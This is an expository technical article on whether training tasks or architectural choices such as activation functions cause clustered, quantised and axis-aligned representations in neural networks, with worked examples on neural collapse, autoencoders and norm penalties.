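# Whether tasks or architectures cause clustered and quantised representations in neural networks

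## What clustered and quantised representations are

At each layer, a neural network encodes its input as a list of numbers, called the input's representation at that layer. After training, the representations of many inputs often form a few dense groups with little between them, or lie along a few narrow directions, instead of spreading evenly over the available space. Such representations are called clustered. "Quantised" is a narrower term for representations that lie near a few nearly discrete points or directions even though the inputs vary continuously.

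Clusters in a network's representations may simply reflect clusters in its inputs. If the training pictures show cats and lorries and nothing in between, the network may form two clusters because the data has two. If the pictures vary continuously and the network still represents them in clusters, then training created the gaps. The cause may be the task or the formulas that make up the network's architecture.

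### Layers, classifiers and autoencoders

A standard layer first applies an affine map, z = Wx + b, to its input x, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of biases. It then applies a fixed nonlinear function φ, called the activation function, to give h = φ(z). Each entry of h is the activity of one neuron. Common choices of φ act on each entry separately. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, tanh maps every number into the range from −1 to 1, and the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), maps every number into the range from 0 to 1. Without φ, a stack of layers would reduce to a single affine map.

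Suppose a layer has two neurons, with weight rows (1, −1) and (0.5, 1) and biases 0 and −1. The input (1, 2) gives z = (−1, 1.5), which ReLU turns into (0, 1.5). The representation of this input is therefore the point (0, 1.5) in a plane with one axis per neuron. A layer of 500 neurons represents each input as a point in a space with 500 axes. A latent layer is an internal layer whose representations researchers study.

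Training adjusts W and b but usually not the activation function φ. Designers typically choose φ in advance, which makes it part of the architecture, as noted in the lecture notes *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems* (2025). The term "functional form" refers to the mathematical shape of a network's parts, such as φ, as distinct from the weights it learns.

Papers differ on where in a layer they measure representations. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026), a mathematical paper on why trained networks and brains come to resemble each other, uses z, the values before the activation function. A sigmoid's output lies between 0 and 1 whatever the network has learned, so some of the structure measured after it may be trivial.

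One of the two kinds of network that recur in this debate is the classifier, which sorts inputs into classes. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) describes a classifier as a long series of layers that computes a feature vector h(x), followed by a final linear layer that computes one score per class from h(x) and picks the highest. If the input is a cat, h(x) only has to preserve the fact that it is a cat.

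An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input. An encoder maps the input to a latent layer, usually a narrow one, and a decoder reconstructs the input from that layer. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, trained autoencoders with latent layers of 18 neurons on CIFAR, a collection of small colour photographs of 3,072 numbers each. If two different photographs map to the same latent point, the decoder produces the same picture for both and gets at least one of them wrong. Merging inputs therefore makes an autoencoder less accurate, whereas a classifier can merge pictures of the same class without losing accuracy. Clusters are unsurprising in a classifier but need more explaining in an autoencoder, which is one reason Bird used autoencoders. The other is that a classifier's labels usually assign one output axis to each class,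 so the output already has special directions, whatever the activation function.

### Points, rays and corners

The word "clustered" can refer to at least three shapes, and much confusion comes from conflating them. With two neurons, we can draw each shape on paper.

When representations cluster at points, every cat lands close to (2, 1) and every dog close to (−1, 2), with nothing in between. Vectors within a group have nearly the same direction and length. The best-known example is neural collapse, in which a classifier's last-layer representations converge to one point per class and the points are evenly spaced.

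Representations form rays when they lie along distinct lines out from the origin. For example, some inputs might land at (0.5, 0.5), (1, 1) and (3, 3), while others lie along a second line. Direction is nearly discrete, but magnitude can vary freely and carry information, such as how strongly an input shows some property. Bird's autoencoders with an ordinary tanh developed narrow beams of this kind.

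When representations sit at the *corners of a cube*, each neuron is either fully on or fully off. With two sigmoid neurons, the representations sit near (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the corners of a square. With three, they sit near the corners of a cube. Each neuron is discretised, but there can still be many groups. Eighteen neurons have 262,144 on–off patterns, enough to give every picture in a fair-sized dataset its own corner.

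Of the three shapes, only the corners line up with the neurons by construction. Axis alignment is the tendency of representations to lie along the directions of single neurons, and it is separate from clustering. For example, if one tight group of points is at (3, 0) and another is at (0, 3), each group has its own neuron. Rotating both groups by 45 degrees about the origin moves them to about (2.1, 2.1) and (−2.1, 2.1). They are as tight and as far apart as before, but both neurons now respond to both groups. A representation can also be aligned without having clusters, as when it forms a single smooth cloud three times as long in the direction of the first neuron as across it.

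In a network without activation functions, the neuron axes have no special role. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) illustrates this with two linear layers, f(x) = W₂W₁x. Rotating the hidden layer and undoing the rotation in W₂ leaves every output the same, so a single neuron could stand for anything. An elementwise activation function, which acts on each neuron separately, removes most of this freedom. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), an influential study of how small networks store many features in few neurons, uses the term "privileged basis" for axes that the architecture makes special in this way. According to the paper, such a basis encourages features to align with neurons, but often they still do not.

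In machine learning, "quantisation" more commonly means rounding weights to save memory or using a built-in codebook of allowed vectors, but this section uses neither meaning. *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features* (2018) used the word in another sense. In its one-dimensional examples, the kinks (the input values at which a ReLU neuron switches on) settled on a discrete set of positions during training. This result describes the fitted function and doesn't show how the representations of inputs are distributed.

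### A number for clustering

The simplest measure of clustering divides the variance within clusters by the variance between them. For example, the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 9, 10, 11 form two clusters with means of 2 and 10, and the overall mean is 6. The squared distances of the numbers from their own cluster's mean add up to 4, so the variance within clusters is 4/6, or about 0.67. Each cluster's mean is 4 away from the overall mean, so the variance between clusters is 16. The ratio is 0.67/16, or about 0.04. It reaches zero when every cluster shrinks to a single point.

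For vectors, the ratio is calculated the same way, with squared lengths in place of squared differences. Xu and Liu (2023) call it "squared distance" and compare it with alternative measures in *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks*. Rotating all the representations together or scaling them by a common factor does not change the ratio, so it measures only clustering, and axis alignment needs a separate test.

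A middling ratio is easy to misread. The evenly spaced numbers 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 have no gap between clusters, but cutting them in the middle gives a ratio of 0.30. Any continuous, uniform stretch of numbers cut in half gives a third. Two perfect rays, with points at (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0) and at (0, 1), (0, 2), (0, 3), also give a third. The measure counts the free variation in magnitude along each ray as spread, so an exact quantisation of direction scores no better than a uniform line cut arbitrarily in half.

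Cosine similarity solves this problem because it measures the cosine of the angle between two vectors and ignores their length, so it equals exactly 1 within each of those two rays. *Towards Understanding Neural Collapse* (2023) uses it to study classifiers, but notes that for them it tests only a necessary condition for collapse, since representations can share a direction without sharing a point. When cosine similarity within groups is high, a low variance ratio therefore indicates points and a high ratio indicates rays.

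The plain ratio can also mislead in wide layers, because it includes variance in directions that the final layer ignores. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) warns that it can give a poor score to a representation whose classes are well separated for the classifier. Xu and Liu observed this in ResNet50, a standard image network, during training on the ImageNet photographs. The spread within classes fell steadily along the directions that distinguish the class means but kept growing in all the others, so whether the network's representations "collapsed" depends on which directions are counted.

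### What training prefers

Training usually uses gradient descent. A loss function measures how wrong the outputs are, and each step moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The stochastic version estimates that direction from a small batch of examples at each step. Papyan and colleagues used batches of 128 for most of their datasets.

Weight decay adds a penalty to the loss, (λ/2)‖W‖², proportional to the sum of the squared weights. With step size η, each gradient step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, then applies the update from the original loss. This shrinkage is slow but adds up over a long training run. Papyan and colleagues set λ to 0.0005 for all their datasets except ImageNet. At that value, in plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.1, a weight that did nothing to lower the original loss would lose about 40 per cent of its size over ten thousand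 steps.

Such pressures matter because a large network can usually fit its training data in many ways. An inductive bias is whatever makes training favour one solution over others that fit equally well. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, separates restriction biases, which rule solutions out, from soft biases, which only favour some over others. With a soft bias, for example, a high-order polynomial with a heavy penalty on its higher-order terms can still fit a complicated curve, but it will fit a straight line to points that lie on one. Wilson notes that the architecture can also induce soft biases. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes the inductive bias of deep learning as implicit, because no one designed the learning algorithm to have it.

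Changing a network's activation function can change its simplicity bias. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) learned new activation functions for particular datasets and got better generalisation on tabular data, regression and algorithmic tasks, while ReLU already suited the classic image datasets very well. This result concerns the functions that networks learn and doesn't show that their internal representations changed shape.

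A network's outputs do not determine its hidden representations. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) derived formulas for all the perfect solutions of a two-layer linear network. To demonstrate the freedom this leaves, they chose a perfect solution in which the hidden representations of the items in a small learning task trace the outline of an elephant. They also studied the solutions with the smallest total squared weights, which are the ones weight decay pushes towards. In these, the training data completely determine the similarities between representations. The whole arrangement can still be rotated or reflected, because this leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged.

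So in a linear network, a preference for small weights can determine the shape of the cloud but cannot align it with the neuron axes. If clusters in real networks lie on those axes, something else must cause the alignment. The elementwise activation function is the obvious candidate, though Bird also lists optimisers, normalisation and the random starting weights.

### Two explanations

Clustering has two proposed causes, the task and the network's functional form. Task-required clustering, which Bird calls "task-necessitated collapse", is clustering that the task forces on any adequate solution under specified conditions. Form-induced clustering appears or disappears when the functional form changes and the task stays fixed. Bird argues that functional form is the cause, citing autoencoders in which changing only the activation function largely removed the beams.

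Yamins and Nayebi come close to the opposite view. They prove that if two sufficiently economical networks solve a sufficiently hard task, and their representations in adjacent layers are the same up to an affine map, then the networks must also match neuron by neuron. They interpret this as showing that hard tasks cause privileged axes. But the theorem assumes that the networks apply ReLU, or a smoothed version of it, to each neuron separately. This activation function supplies the axes, and the hard task ensures that the network uses them, so the result is a weaker rebuttal than it sounds.

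Which account is right matters for interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network computes from its internal activity. Researchers have interpreted individual neurons as detectors of edges or curves, and separate clusters as separate concepts. If the task forces the clusters, these interpretations reflect the problem, and another competent network should support them. If the clusters come from the activation function, the interpretations may partly reflect a design choice made for speed or out of habit. Bird expects many current tools to work less well on networks whose activation functions treat all directions alike, because the tools rely on clusters being separable. Researchers can test this prediction by changing the activation function and looking for the same concepts again.

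## What it means for a task to require clusters

The definition of task-required clustering does not specify which solutions count as adequate or which conditions apply, and people interpret it in at least four ways.

Clustering is "fit-required" if it appears in every exact solution, meaning every setting of the weights that gives the right outputs on the training data. It is "cost-required" if it appears in every solution that minimises a stated quantity, such as the size of the weights or the extra error that noise causes. It is "training-required" if it appears in every solution that training finds. It is "form-independent" if it remains when the functional form changes, for example when the network uses a new activation function.

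For a given network, fit-required clustering is the strongest claim, because if every exact solution has clusters, the lowest-cost one does too. Cost-required clustering does not guarantee training-required clustering, since gradient descent may not reach the lowest-cost solution. Form-independence is a separate question that we can ask in each of the other cases.

### Four inputs and two labels

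Suppose a classifier has four training inputs, labelled +1, +1, −1 and −1. The unconstrained features model simplifies the network by treating its last hidden vectors as free variables h₁ to h₄, regardless of how the network computes them. These vectors are defined only for the training inputs, so the model cannot generalise to new inputs, as *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020) notes. The final layer is a readout vector w, and the fit is exact when w·h equals the label for every input.

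Let w = (1, 0). The first coordinate of each h must then equal the label, but the second can be anything. The vectors (1, 2), (1, −2), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) fit the labels exactly, but they are not clustered, since their variance is 2.5 within classes and 1 between classes. The vectors (1, 0), (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (−1, 0) also fit exactly and form a single point per class, so the task allows collapse but does not require it.

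An exact solution has the form h = y·w/|w|² + u, where y is the label and u is any vector orthogonal to w. The squared length of h is 1/|w|² + |u|². If we add a penalty on the squared lengths of the hidden vectors, any nonzero u raises the penalty without improving the fit, so the optimal solution has u = 0. The penalty therefore requires each class to collapse to a single point.

The penalty also has to limit w, because otherwise the network could shrink h indefinitely by enlarging w. If the penalty is |w|² plus the four squared lengths, it equals |w|² + 4/|w|², which is smallest when |w|² = 2. This fixes the length of w but not its direction, so the two points can lie along any line through the origin and need not align with the neuron axes.

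With only one hidden neuron, no direction is orthogonal to w, so an exact fit requires h = y/w, which forces the hidden values onto two points. But this depends on what counts as solving the task. If the classifier only has to get the sign right, hidden values of 0.1 and 50 can both represent +1, and the task no longer requires two points.

### Why a penalty on weights is a different penalty

In practice, training usually penalises the weights rather than the hidden vectors. The two penalties can lead to opposite solutions, for example in a small ReLU network without biases. Suppose the inputs (3, 1, 0, 0) and (−3, 1, 0, 0) have the label +1, and (0, 0, 3, 1) and (0, 0, −3, 1) have the label −1.

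One solution gives both inputs in each class the same representation. The first neuron reads the second coordinate and the second neuron reads the fourth, so both +1 inputs become (1, 0) and both −1 inputs become (0, 1). The readout weights are (1, −1). The network has four nonzero weights, each of size 1, so the squared weights add up to 4.

Another solution gives each input its own neuron. Incoming weights of (0.3, 0.1, 0, 0) produce 1 for the first input and −0.8 for the second, which ReLU turns into 0. These weights are small because the input is long in that direction. Scaling the incoming weights up and the outgoing weight down by the same factor leaves the output unchanged, and the factor that minimises the sum of a neuron's squared weights brings it to about 0.63. The total for four such neurons is about 2.53, well below 4. A duality argument shows that no bias-free ReLU network with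 one hidden layer, however wide, can solve the task with a smaller total, and that every network that matches this total gives the four inputs perpendicular hidden vectors, so the weight penalty rules out collapse here.

A penalty on the squared hidden vectors and the readout reverses the order. With the best scaling, the penalty is about 5.66 for the merged solution and 8 for the separate one. This penalty excludes the weights that compute the hidden vectors from the input, which merging makes larger in this example.

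A weight penalty can also affect examples differently. *Feature Collapse* (Laurent, von Brecht and Bresson, 2023) reports this in a network that classified artificial sentences. The sentences used 1,200 words belonging to three concepts, and words of the same concept were interchangeable for the task. Each word's representation was its own vector of weights, so the penalty acted directly on representations. When all words were equally frequent, the words of each concept collapsed to a point. When a few words were common and most were rare, as in natural text, the words of each concept formed a ray, with the common words further from the origin.

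The penalty applies to each word's vector once, however often the word occurs. Lengthening a common word's vector lowers the loss in many sentences but adds to the penalty only once, so common words get longer vectors. If the penalty applied at every occurrence, frequency would scale the penalty and the benefit equally and cancel out. Laurent and colleagues also added LayerNorm, which rescales each vector to a fixed mean and spread, and the vectors formed points again. The same task therefore produced points or rays depending on word frequencies and on a component of the architecture. Laurent and colleagues report the same pattern without weight decay, so the penalty is not the whole cause.

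The choice of penalty may matter less in large image classifiers. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) compared the two penalties in ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, and found comparable collapse. Test accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs was 78.42 per cent with ordinary weight decay and 77.92 per cent with the penalty on features. However, the comparison covers only one architecture and two easy datasets.

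Even a penalty on the hidden vectors does not guarantee collapse when a real network has to compute them. *Beyond Unconstrained Features* (Hong and Ling, 2024) analyses ReLU networks with such a penalty. With two layers, the solution that minimises the penalised loss may not collapse if the inputs have too few dimensions, however wide the network is. At moderate dimensions, the outcome depends mainly on how well the data separates the classes. With three layers, a wide enough first layer is sufficient for collapse. Two layers can fail, for example, when x and −x have the same label. A ReLU neuron without a bias responds equally to both only when both responses are zero, so the network cannot give them the same hidden vector and still classify them.

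### The same function with different representations

Braun and colleagues worked out which objectives tie representation to function in two-layer linear networks, f(x) = W₂W₁x, where the hidden vector is h = W₁x. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, leaves the outputs the same, so two networks can compute the same function even if their hidden vectors are rotated, stretched or sheared relative to each other. A wide hidden layer allows still more variation, because it can carry differences between inputs that the readout ignores, like the vector u above.

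A network can achieve the best possible generalisation, or the best possible robustness to input noise, with almost any arrangement of hidden vectors. Input noise reaches the output through the product W₂W₁, so robustness to it constrains that product but not how the product is split between the two layers. Error on new data also depends only on the product.

If the noise is instead in the weights, a random error in W₂ is multiplied by h, so the loss it adds grows with the squared length of h. A random error in W₁ passes through W₂, so the loss it adds grows with the squared size of W₂. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss is a constant plus a multiple of ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², where X holds all the training inputs. This is the penalty on hidden vectors and readout from the four-input example. In a linear network, then, the penalty amounts to requiring robustness to weight noise, so it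 has a more natural motivation than it first seems to.

Minimising either this cost or the total squared weights completely determines the similarities between hidden vectors. The formulas also imply that in both cases h is a linear function of the network's output. Inputs with the same output therefore share a hidden vector, so a network that fits the labels exactly has one hidden vector per label. If the outputs vary continuously, the hidden vectors do too, so the cost creates clusters only because the labels are discrete.

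The two costs still produce different arrangements. In a task that linked items to their places in a hierarchy, minimising hidden vectors and readout produced similarities that mirrored the hierarchy. Minimising total weights produced similarities that reflected both the hierarchy and the statistics of the inputs. The two costs produce the same arrangement if the input features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Even here, then, the representation depends on the cost as well as the task.

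Braun and colleagues tested how far this holds in a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons, trained on the MNIST handwritten digits. They reshaped its hidden activity for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted class of any training image. So a ReLU network of that width does not require class clusters, in the fit-required sense, to classify the digits.

They also altered eight trained networks without changing the functions they computed, for example by rescaling or duplicating neurons, or by adding neurons with no outgoing weights. With almost no noise in the weights, the test error did not change. With more noise, the networks with rescaled, duplicated or useless neurons got worse faster than the originals, although duplication did less harm because it averaged out some of the noise. This agrees with the linear theory, but they call the preference for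 task-specific representations an inductive bias, not a general principle.

### What training finds

Gradient descent may not reach the optimal solution, so the claim that training requires clustering needs its own evidence. *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues, 2024) proves that each class's representations nearly collapse to a point in trained networks that end in at least two linear layers. The paper argues that putting a simple penalty on features that can be chosen freely is "far from being equivalent to end-to-end training".

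If the outputs are almost exact, variation within a class can remain only in directions that the readout ignores. Weight decay gradually balances neighbouring linear layers. If W₁ now stands for the second-to-last layer and W₂ for the last, this means that W₂ᵀW₂ comes close to W₁W₁ᵀ. The earlier layer then produces almost nothing in the directions that the later one ignores, and the leftover variation disappears. This argument does not apply to the small ReLU network above because its readout directly follows a ReLU layer. The theorem also needs a first layer with at least as many neurons as training examples, later layers that never widen, smooth activation functions and suitable starting weights. The requirement for clusters therefore comes partly from the architecture.

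Training can favour some geometries over others even without a regularisation penalty. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, studied deep linear networks trained without regularisation and found that depth pushes gradient descent away from neural collapse, towards arrangements that occupy fewer dimensions. Greater width had the opposite effect in randomly initialised networks. So the favoured geometry changes with depth and width, even when the labels stay the same.

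Comparing trained networks does not settle whether a task requires clusters either. Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained thousands of networks on memory and decision-making tasks and found that equally successful ones could have very different internal solutions. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) describes a solvable type of deep linear network in which representations align perfectly, and attributes this to the training process, which maximises entropy. Neither result is about clustering, but they show that networks can perform equally well without sharing a representation, and that a shared representation may come from training rather than the task.

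### Reconstruction penalises clusters

Merging inputs costs an autoencoder accuracy, and for continuous inputs we can calculate how much.

Suppose an input is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the network stores only which of k equal cells contains the input. The best reconstruction is the middle of the cell. The error is then uniform between −1/(2k) and 1/(2k), so the mean squared error is 1/(12k²). One cell gives 1/12, the full variance of the input. Ten cells give 1/1,200, which is 1 per cent of the variance. The error is above zero for every finite k, so the network can't reconstruct the input exactly from a finite set of points.

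But ten cells already do well, and a suitable penalty on the number of cells could make ten the best choice. If the penalty is 1/6,000 per cell, the total loss with k cells is 1/(12k²) + k/6,000, which is smallest at k = 10. Quantisation is then cost-required in a reconstruction task. Ordinary weight decay does not penalise the number of cells in this way, so this example does not explain clusters in ordinary autoencoders.

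Snapping inputs to rays loses less than snapping them to points because it keeps magnitude. For example, if inputs follow a two-dimensional standard Gaussian, whose coordinates x₁ and x₂ each have variance 1, snapping each input to the nearer axis keeps the coordinate with the larger absolute value and sets the other to zero. The mean squared error is therefore the average of the smaller of x₁² and x₂². The two squares add up to 2 on average and differ by 4/π on average, so the smaller one averages 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36, which is 18 per cent of the total variance of 2.

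The result is four rays, one along each half-axis. Replacing each ray with its best single point exactly doubles the error, to 2 − 4/π, or about 0.73. Using eight evenly spaced rays instead of four lowers the error to about 0.10. An autoencoder with many rays may therefore lose so little accuracy that a weak bias from elsewhere could outweigh the loss. Reconstruction quality, whether poor or good, is not a reliable test of whether a representation is quantised.

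These calculations assume continuous inputs that fill the space. If the data has gaps, a faithful autoencoder may preserve them. Because uneven density may therefore come from the data, Bird tests whether the activation function is responsible by looking for a repeated arrangement around the directions that the function makes special. This arrangement should disappear when the function treats all directions alike.

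### Tests that separate task from form

The comparison can change the form and keep the task, change the task and keep the form, or change both. The ReLU example shows how these choices can lead to different conclusions. The labels and the objective, minimising total squared weights, stay the same across two activation functions and two sets of inputs. In one set, the inputs of each class are (3, 1) and (−3, 1) in that class's own pair of coordinates, as before. In the other, they are (1, 3) and (−1, 3), which point in more similar directions. The table shows what happens to inputs with the same label in every solution that minimises total squared weights.

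| Hidden layer | Inputs (±3, 1) | Inputs (±1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, no activation function | Merge | Merge |
| ReLU | Stay apart | Merge |

With inputs at (±1, 3), a single ReLU neuron can handle a whole class efficiently, so merging is the better solution. A researcher who tested only these inputs would conclude that the activation function makes no difference. Another who tested only ReLU would see clusters appear and disappear as the inputs changed, and might attribute them entirely to the task. Only the full table shows that the activation function changes how the clusters depend on the inputs.

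If clusters disappear after a change of form, the clustering depends on the form, though the task may still contribute to it. In the left-hand column of the table, for example, switching from a linear layer to ReLU removes the clusters, but the linear network has clusters because the labels are discrete. The comparison is fair only if both networks solve the task about equally well, because a network that has barely learned its task may lack clusters for that reason alone.

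Clusters that survive a change of activation function are better evidence that the task requires them if the functions differ substantially. ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid have different graphs, but all three act on each neuron separately, so reordering their inputs reorders their outputs in the same way. Clusters that appear with all three could come from the task or from this shared symmetry, and testing a fourth elementwise function would not show which. Switching to a function that treats all directions alike, as in Bird's autoencoders, is more informative.

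Clusters that remain even after that swap are better evidence that the task causes them, though not proof. Bird notes that networks of this kind can still form clusters through their biases, and suggests that the task would probably cause these. That inference is sound only if the data, the optimiser and the starting weights have also been ruled out as causes.

Changing the task while keeping the form fixed has a similar limit. If the clusters regroup when the labels change, the labels influence which inputs cluster together in that architecture, but the activation function may still be needed for clusters to form at all. If the same arrangement around the neuron axes appears under many unrelated tasks, no single task can explain it. The cause could then be anything the runs had in common, including the optimiser and the activation function.

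## How a loss and a norm penalty favour class clusters

The best evidence that a task can produce clusters comes from classifiers. In 2020, Papyan and colleagues reported that image classifiers with different architectures, trained on different data, all moved towards neural collapse. Theorists soon explained this with a simplified model, in which neural collapse minimises the sum of the loss and a norm penalty. They have since restored layers that the model removes, and found that the best arrangement depends on which layers they restore.

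### The 2020 measurements

Papyan and colleagues trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on seven image datasets, from the MNIST digits to ImageNet. VGG is a plain stack of layers, while the other two have shortcuts that carry activity past intermediate layers. They trained 480 networks with a range of learning rates and, for each pairing of architecture and dataset, kept the one with the lowest test error. Each class in a dataset had the same number of training images.

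The loss was cross-entropy. Softmax turns the scores z₁, …, z_K for K classes into probabilities by dividing each e^z by their sum, and cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. The loss can keep falling after the network classifies every training image correctly, because the correct class's probability can always move closer to 1. Papyan and colleagues call training after that point the terminal phase. They trained well into it, for 300 passes through the data on ImageNet and 350 on the other datasets.

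Let h be the last-layer representation of a training image, μᵢ the mean of h over class i, and μ the mean of the class means. Let wᵢ and bᵢ be the final layer's weights and bias for class i. Four trends appeared as training went on:

1. Variability collapse: the covariance within classes, which is the average of (h − μᵢ)(h − μᵢ)ᵀ, tends to zero, so each class shrinks to a point.
2. Even spacing: the lengths |μᵢ − μ| become equal, and the cosine of the angle between μᵢ − μ and μⱼ − μ tends to −1/(K − 1) for every pair of classes.
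3. Self-duality: Wᵀ/‖W‖ − M/‖M‖ tends to zero, where W has the wᵢ as rows and M has the μᵢ − μ as columns. The final layer's weights line up with the class means.
4. Nearest-mean decisions: the class with the highest score wᵢ·h + bᵢ becomes the class with the smallest distance |h − μᵢ|.

Trained networks approach these limits without reaching them exactly. Besides the task, all the experiments shared weight decay and balanced classes, and all three architectures normally use ReLU. The study therefore varied the data and the connections between layers, but not the symmetry of the activation function. The definition of neural collapse also allows any rotation of the whole arrangement, so collapse alone does not imply axis alignment.

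### Three classes at 120 degrees

With three classes, the limiting cosine is −1/2, which corresponds to an angle of 120 degrees. After centring and rescaling, the class means could be (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), the corners of an equilateral triangle around the origin.

If K vectors of length 1 all have the same cosine q with each other, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)q. This cannot be negative, so q is at least −1/(K − 1). The angle between the vectors is widest when q equals this bound. Two classes then point in opposite directions, ten are about 96 degrees apart, and a thousand are barely more than 90 degrees apart. This arrangement is called a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex for short.

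Subtracting the overall mean from the class means lets a ReLU layer show neural collapse. ReLU outputs are never negative, so two of them can be at most 90 degrees apart. But if the class means are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), subtracting their mean gives (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) and its two rearrangements, which are 120 degrees apart.

### Why collapse is the cheapest arrangement

In the unconstrained features model, which *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* introduced, the free last-layer vectors form the columns of a matrix H. The model chooses H and the final layer together to minimise

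average loss(Wh + b, y) + (λ₁/2)‖W‖² + (λ₂/2)‖H‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. Some versions also penalise the bias b. If we leave the bias out, we can see in two steps why cross-entropy leads to collapse.

Suppose two examples of the same class, say two cats, have different vectors h₁ and h₂, and we move both to their midpoint. For a fixed W, cross-entropy is a convex function of h, so the loss at the midpoint is no higher than the average of the two original losses. The average squared length of the two vectors falls by |h₁ − h₂|²/4. Merging the vectors therefore never raises the loss and always lowers the penalty. The same argument works for squared loss. It depends on the penalty on H and the freedom to move the vectors, but not on balanced classes or many dimensions.

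The second step determines how the classes are spaced. Once each class i has a single vector hᵢ, the loss depends on the margins (wᵢ − wⱼ)·hᵢ, which measure how far the correct score exceeds each wrong one. Let t be the average margin over all pairs. Because the loss is convex in the margins, the average loss is at least log(1 + (K − 1)e^(−t)), with equality only when all the margins are equal. The norms limit t to at most ‖W‖‖H̄‖/(K − 1), where H̄ contains the K class vectors. The average margin reaches this limit only if the wᵢ sum to zero and each wᵢ is the same positive multiple of its hᵢ. Together, these conditions make the cosine between any two class vectors −1/(K − 1).

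For example, take three classes with wᵢ = hᵢ and every vector of length 1. If the vectors are 120 degrees apart, all the margins are 1.5 and the average loss is 0.37. If the angles between them are 90, 135 and 135 degrees instead, the norms are the same but the average loss rises to 0.40.

This step assumes the classes are balanced, because it weights every class equally in the average. If cats outnumber dogs, widening the margins of the cats lowers the loss for more examples, so equal margins are no longer optimal. The step also needs at least K − 1 dimensions. For example, three equally spaced directions fit in a plane but not on a line. Without the penalty, the norms could grow without limit, and the loss could approach zero in many different arrangements.

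*A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* proves that, for penalised cross-entropy with at least as many feature dimensions as classes, the simplex arrangements are the only global minima and every other critical point has a direction in which the objective curves downwards. Any training method that can escape these other points will therefore reach collapse in this model, so collapse does not depend on anything peculiar to stochastic gradient descent.

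With squared loss, we can work out the best features directly from the labels. For given outputs Z = WH, the smallest possible penalty is √(λ₁λ₂) times the sum of Z's singular values, which are the strengths of its independent directions. The optimal Z therefore keeps the directions of the label matrix Y but reduces every singular value by the same amount. Classifiers usually use one-hot labels, in which class i has a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. When the classes are balanced, these labels have K equal singular values, so the reduction only rescales Y. Inputs with the same label then get the same feature vector, and inputs with different labels get perpendicular ones, which form a simplex once we subtract their mean. If the model has an unpenalised bias, the bias does this subtraction and the features themselves form a simplex.

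### What the model leaves out

The model contains no images and no network below the last layer, so it makes the same prediction for photographs of cats as for noise if the labels match. This is realistic when a network is large enough to memorise its training set. *On the Optimization Landscape of Neural Collapse under MSE Loss* (2022) cites experiments in which collapse occurred even with random labels. But because the model leaves out the images, it cannot explain why some data might resist collapse.

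Removing the penalty altogether partly avoids the difference between penalising features and penalising weights. *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) showed that for unpenalised cross-entropy, collapse is the only direction of growth that is not a saddle. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025) then proved in *Diagonalizing the Softmax* that gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size shrinks to zero, converges to collapse when the classes are balanced, their number is a power of two, and the starting weights have a special structure. From some of these starting points, the features move away from the simplex before they approach it, or stay near another arrangement for a very long time. In the one-layer model, a penalty is therefore sufficient for collapse but not necessary, because gradient descent on cross-entropy already favours large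 margins for a given norm.

### Restoring ReLU layers

The deep unconstrained features model passes free features through L weight matrices, with a ReLU after each one except the last. The original model has L = 1. Theorists usually study the deep version with squared loss, no biases, balanced one-hot labels and a separate penalty on each weight matrix and on the free features. Without biases, class means count as "evenly spaced" when they are perpendicular to each other and equally long.

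In *Deep Neural Collapse Is Provably Optimal for the Deep Unconstrained Features Model*, Súkeník, Mondelli and Lampert (2023) proved that with two classes, collapse is optimal at any depth L ≥ 2 if the penalty is weak enough. With n examples per class, the product of n and all the penalty coefficients must be below (L − 1)^(L−1)/(2^(L+1) L^(2L)). For L = 3, 50 examples per class and equal coefficients, each coefficient can be up to about 0.05. When the product is below the limit, every optimal solution merges each class to a point in every layer. The class means after each ReLU are perpendicular, although the free features themselves need not be. If the product exceeds the limit, the best solution sets everything to zero.

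This theorem also shows how ReLU can tie clusters to neurons. In the optimal two-class network, the loss and penalty make the representations of the two classes perpendicular. ReLU outputs are never negative, and two vectors with no negative entries can be perpendicular only if no neuron is active in both. Each neuron after a ReLU therefore responds to at most one class.

To test whether a real network could supply the free features, the 2023 paper trained a small deep model to full collapse, froze its layers and attached them to an untrained ResNet20. The ResNet then learned to turn CIFAR-10 photographs into features that restored the collapse. This shows that such a network can supply the features, though the frozen layers had already fixed the target.

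The result changes with more classes. *Neural Collapse versus Low-Rank Bias* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2024) proved that collapse with perpendicular class means is not optimal in the deep model if L ≥ 4 and there are at least six classes, or if L = 3 and there are at least ten. The proof assumes that every layer is at least as wide as the number of classes, and it constructs a solution with a lower total of loss and penalty.

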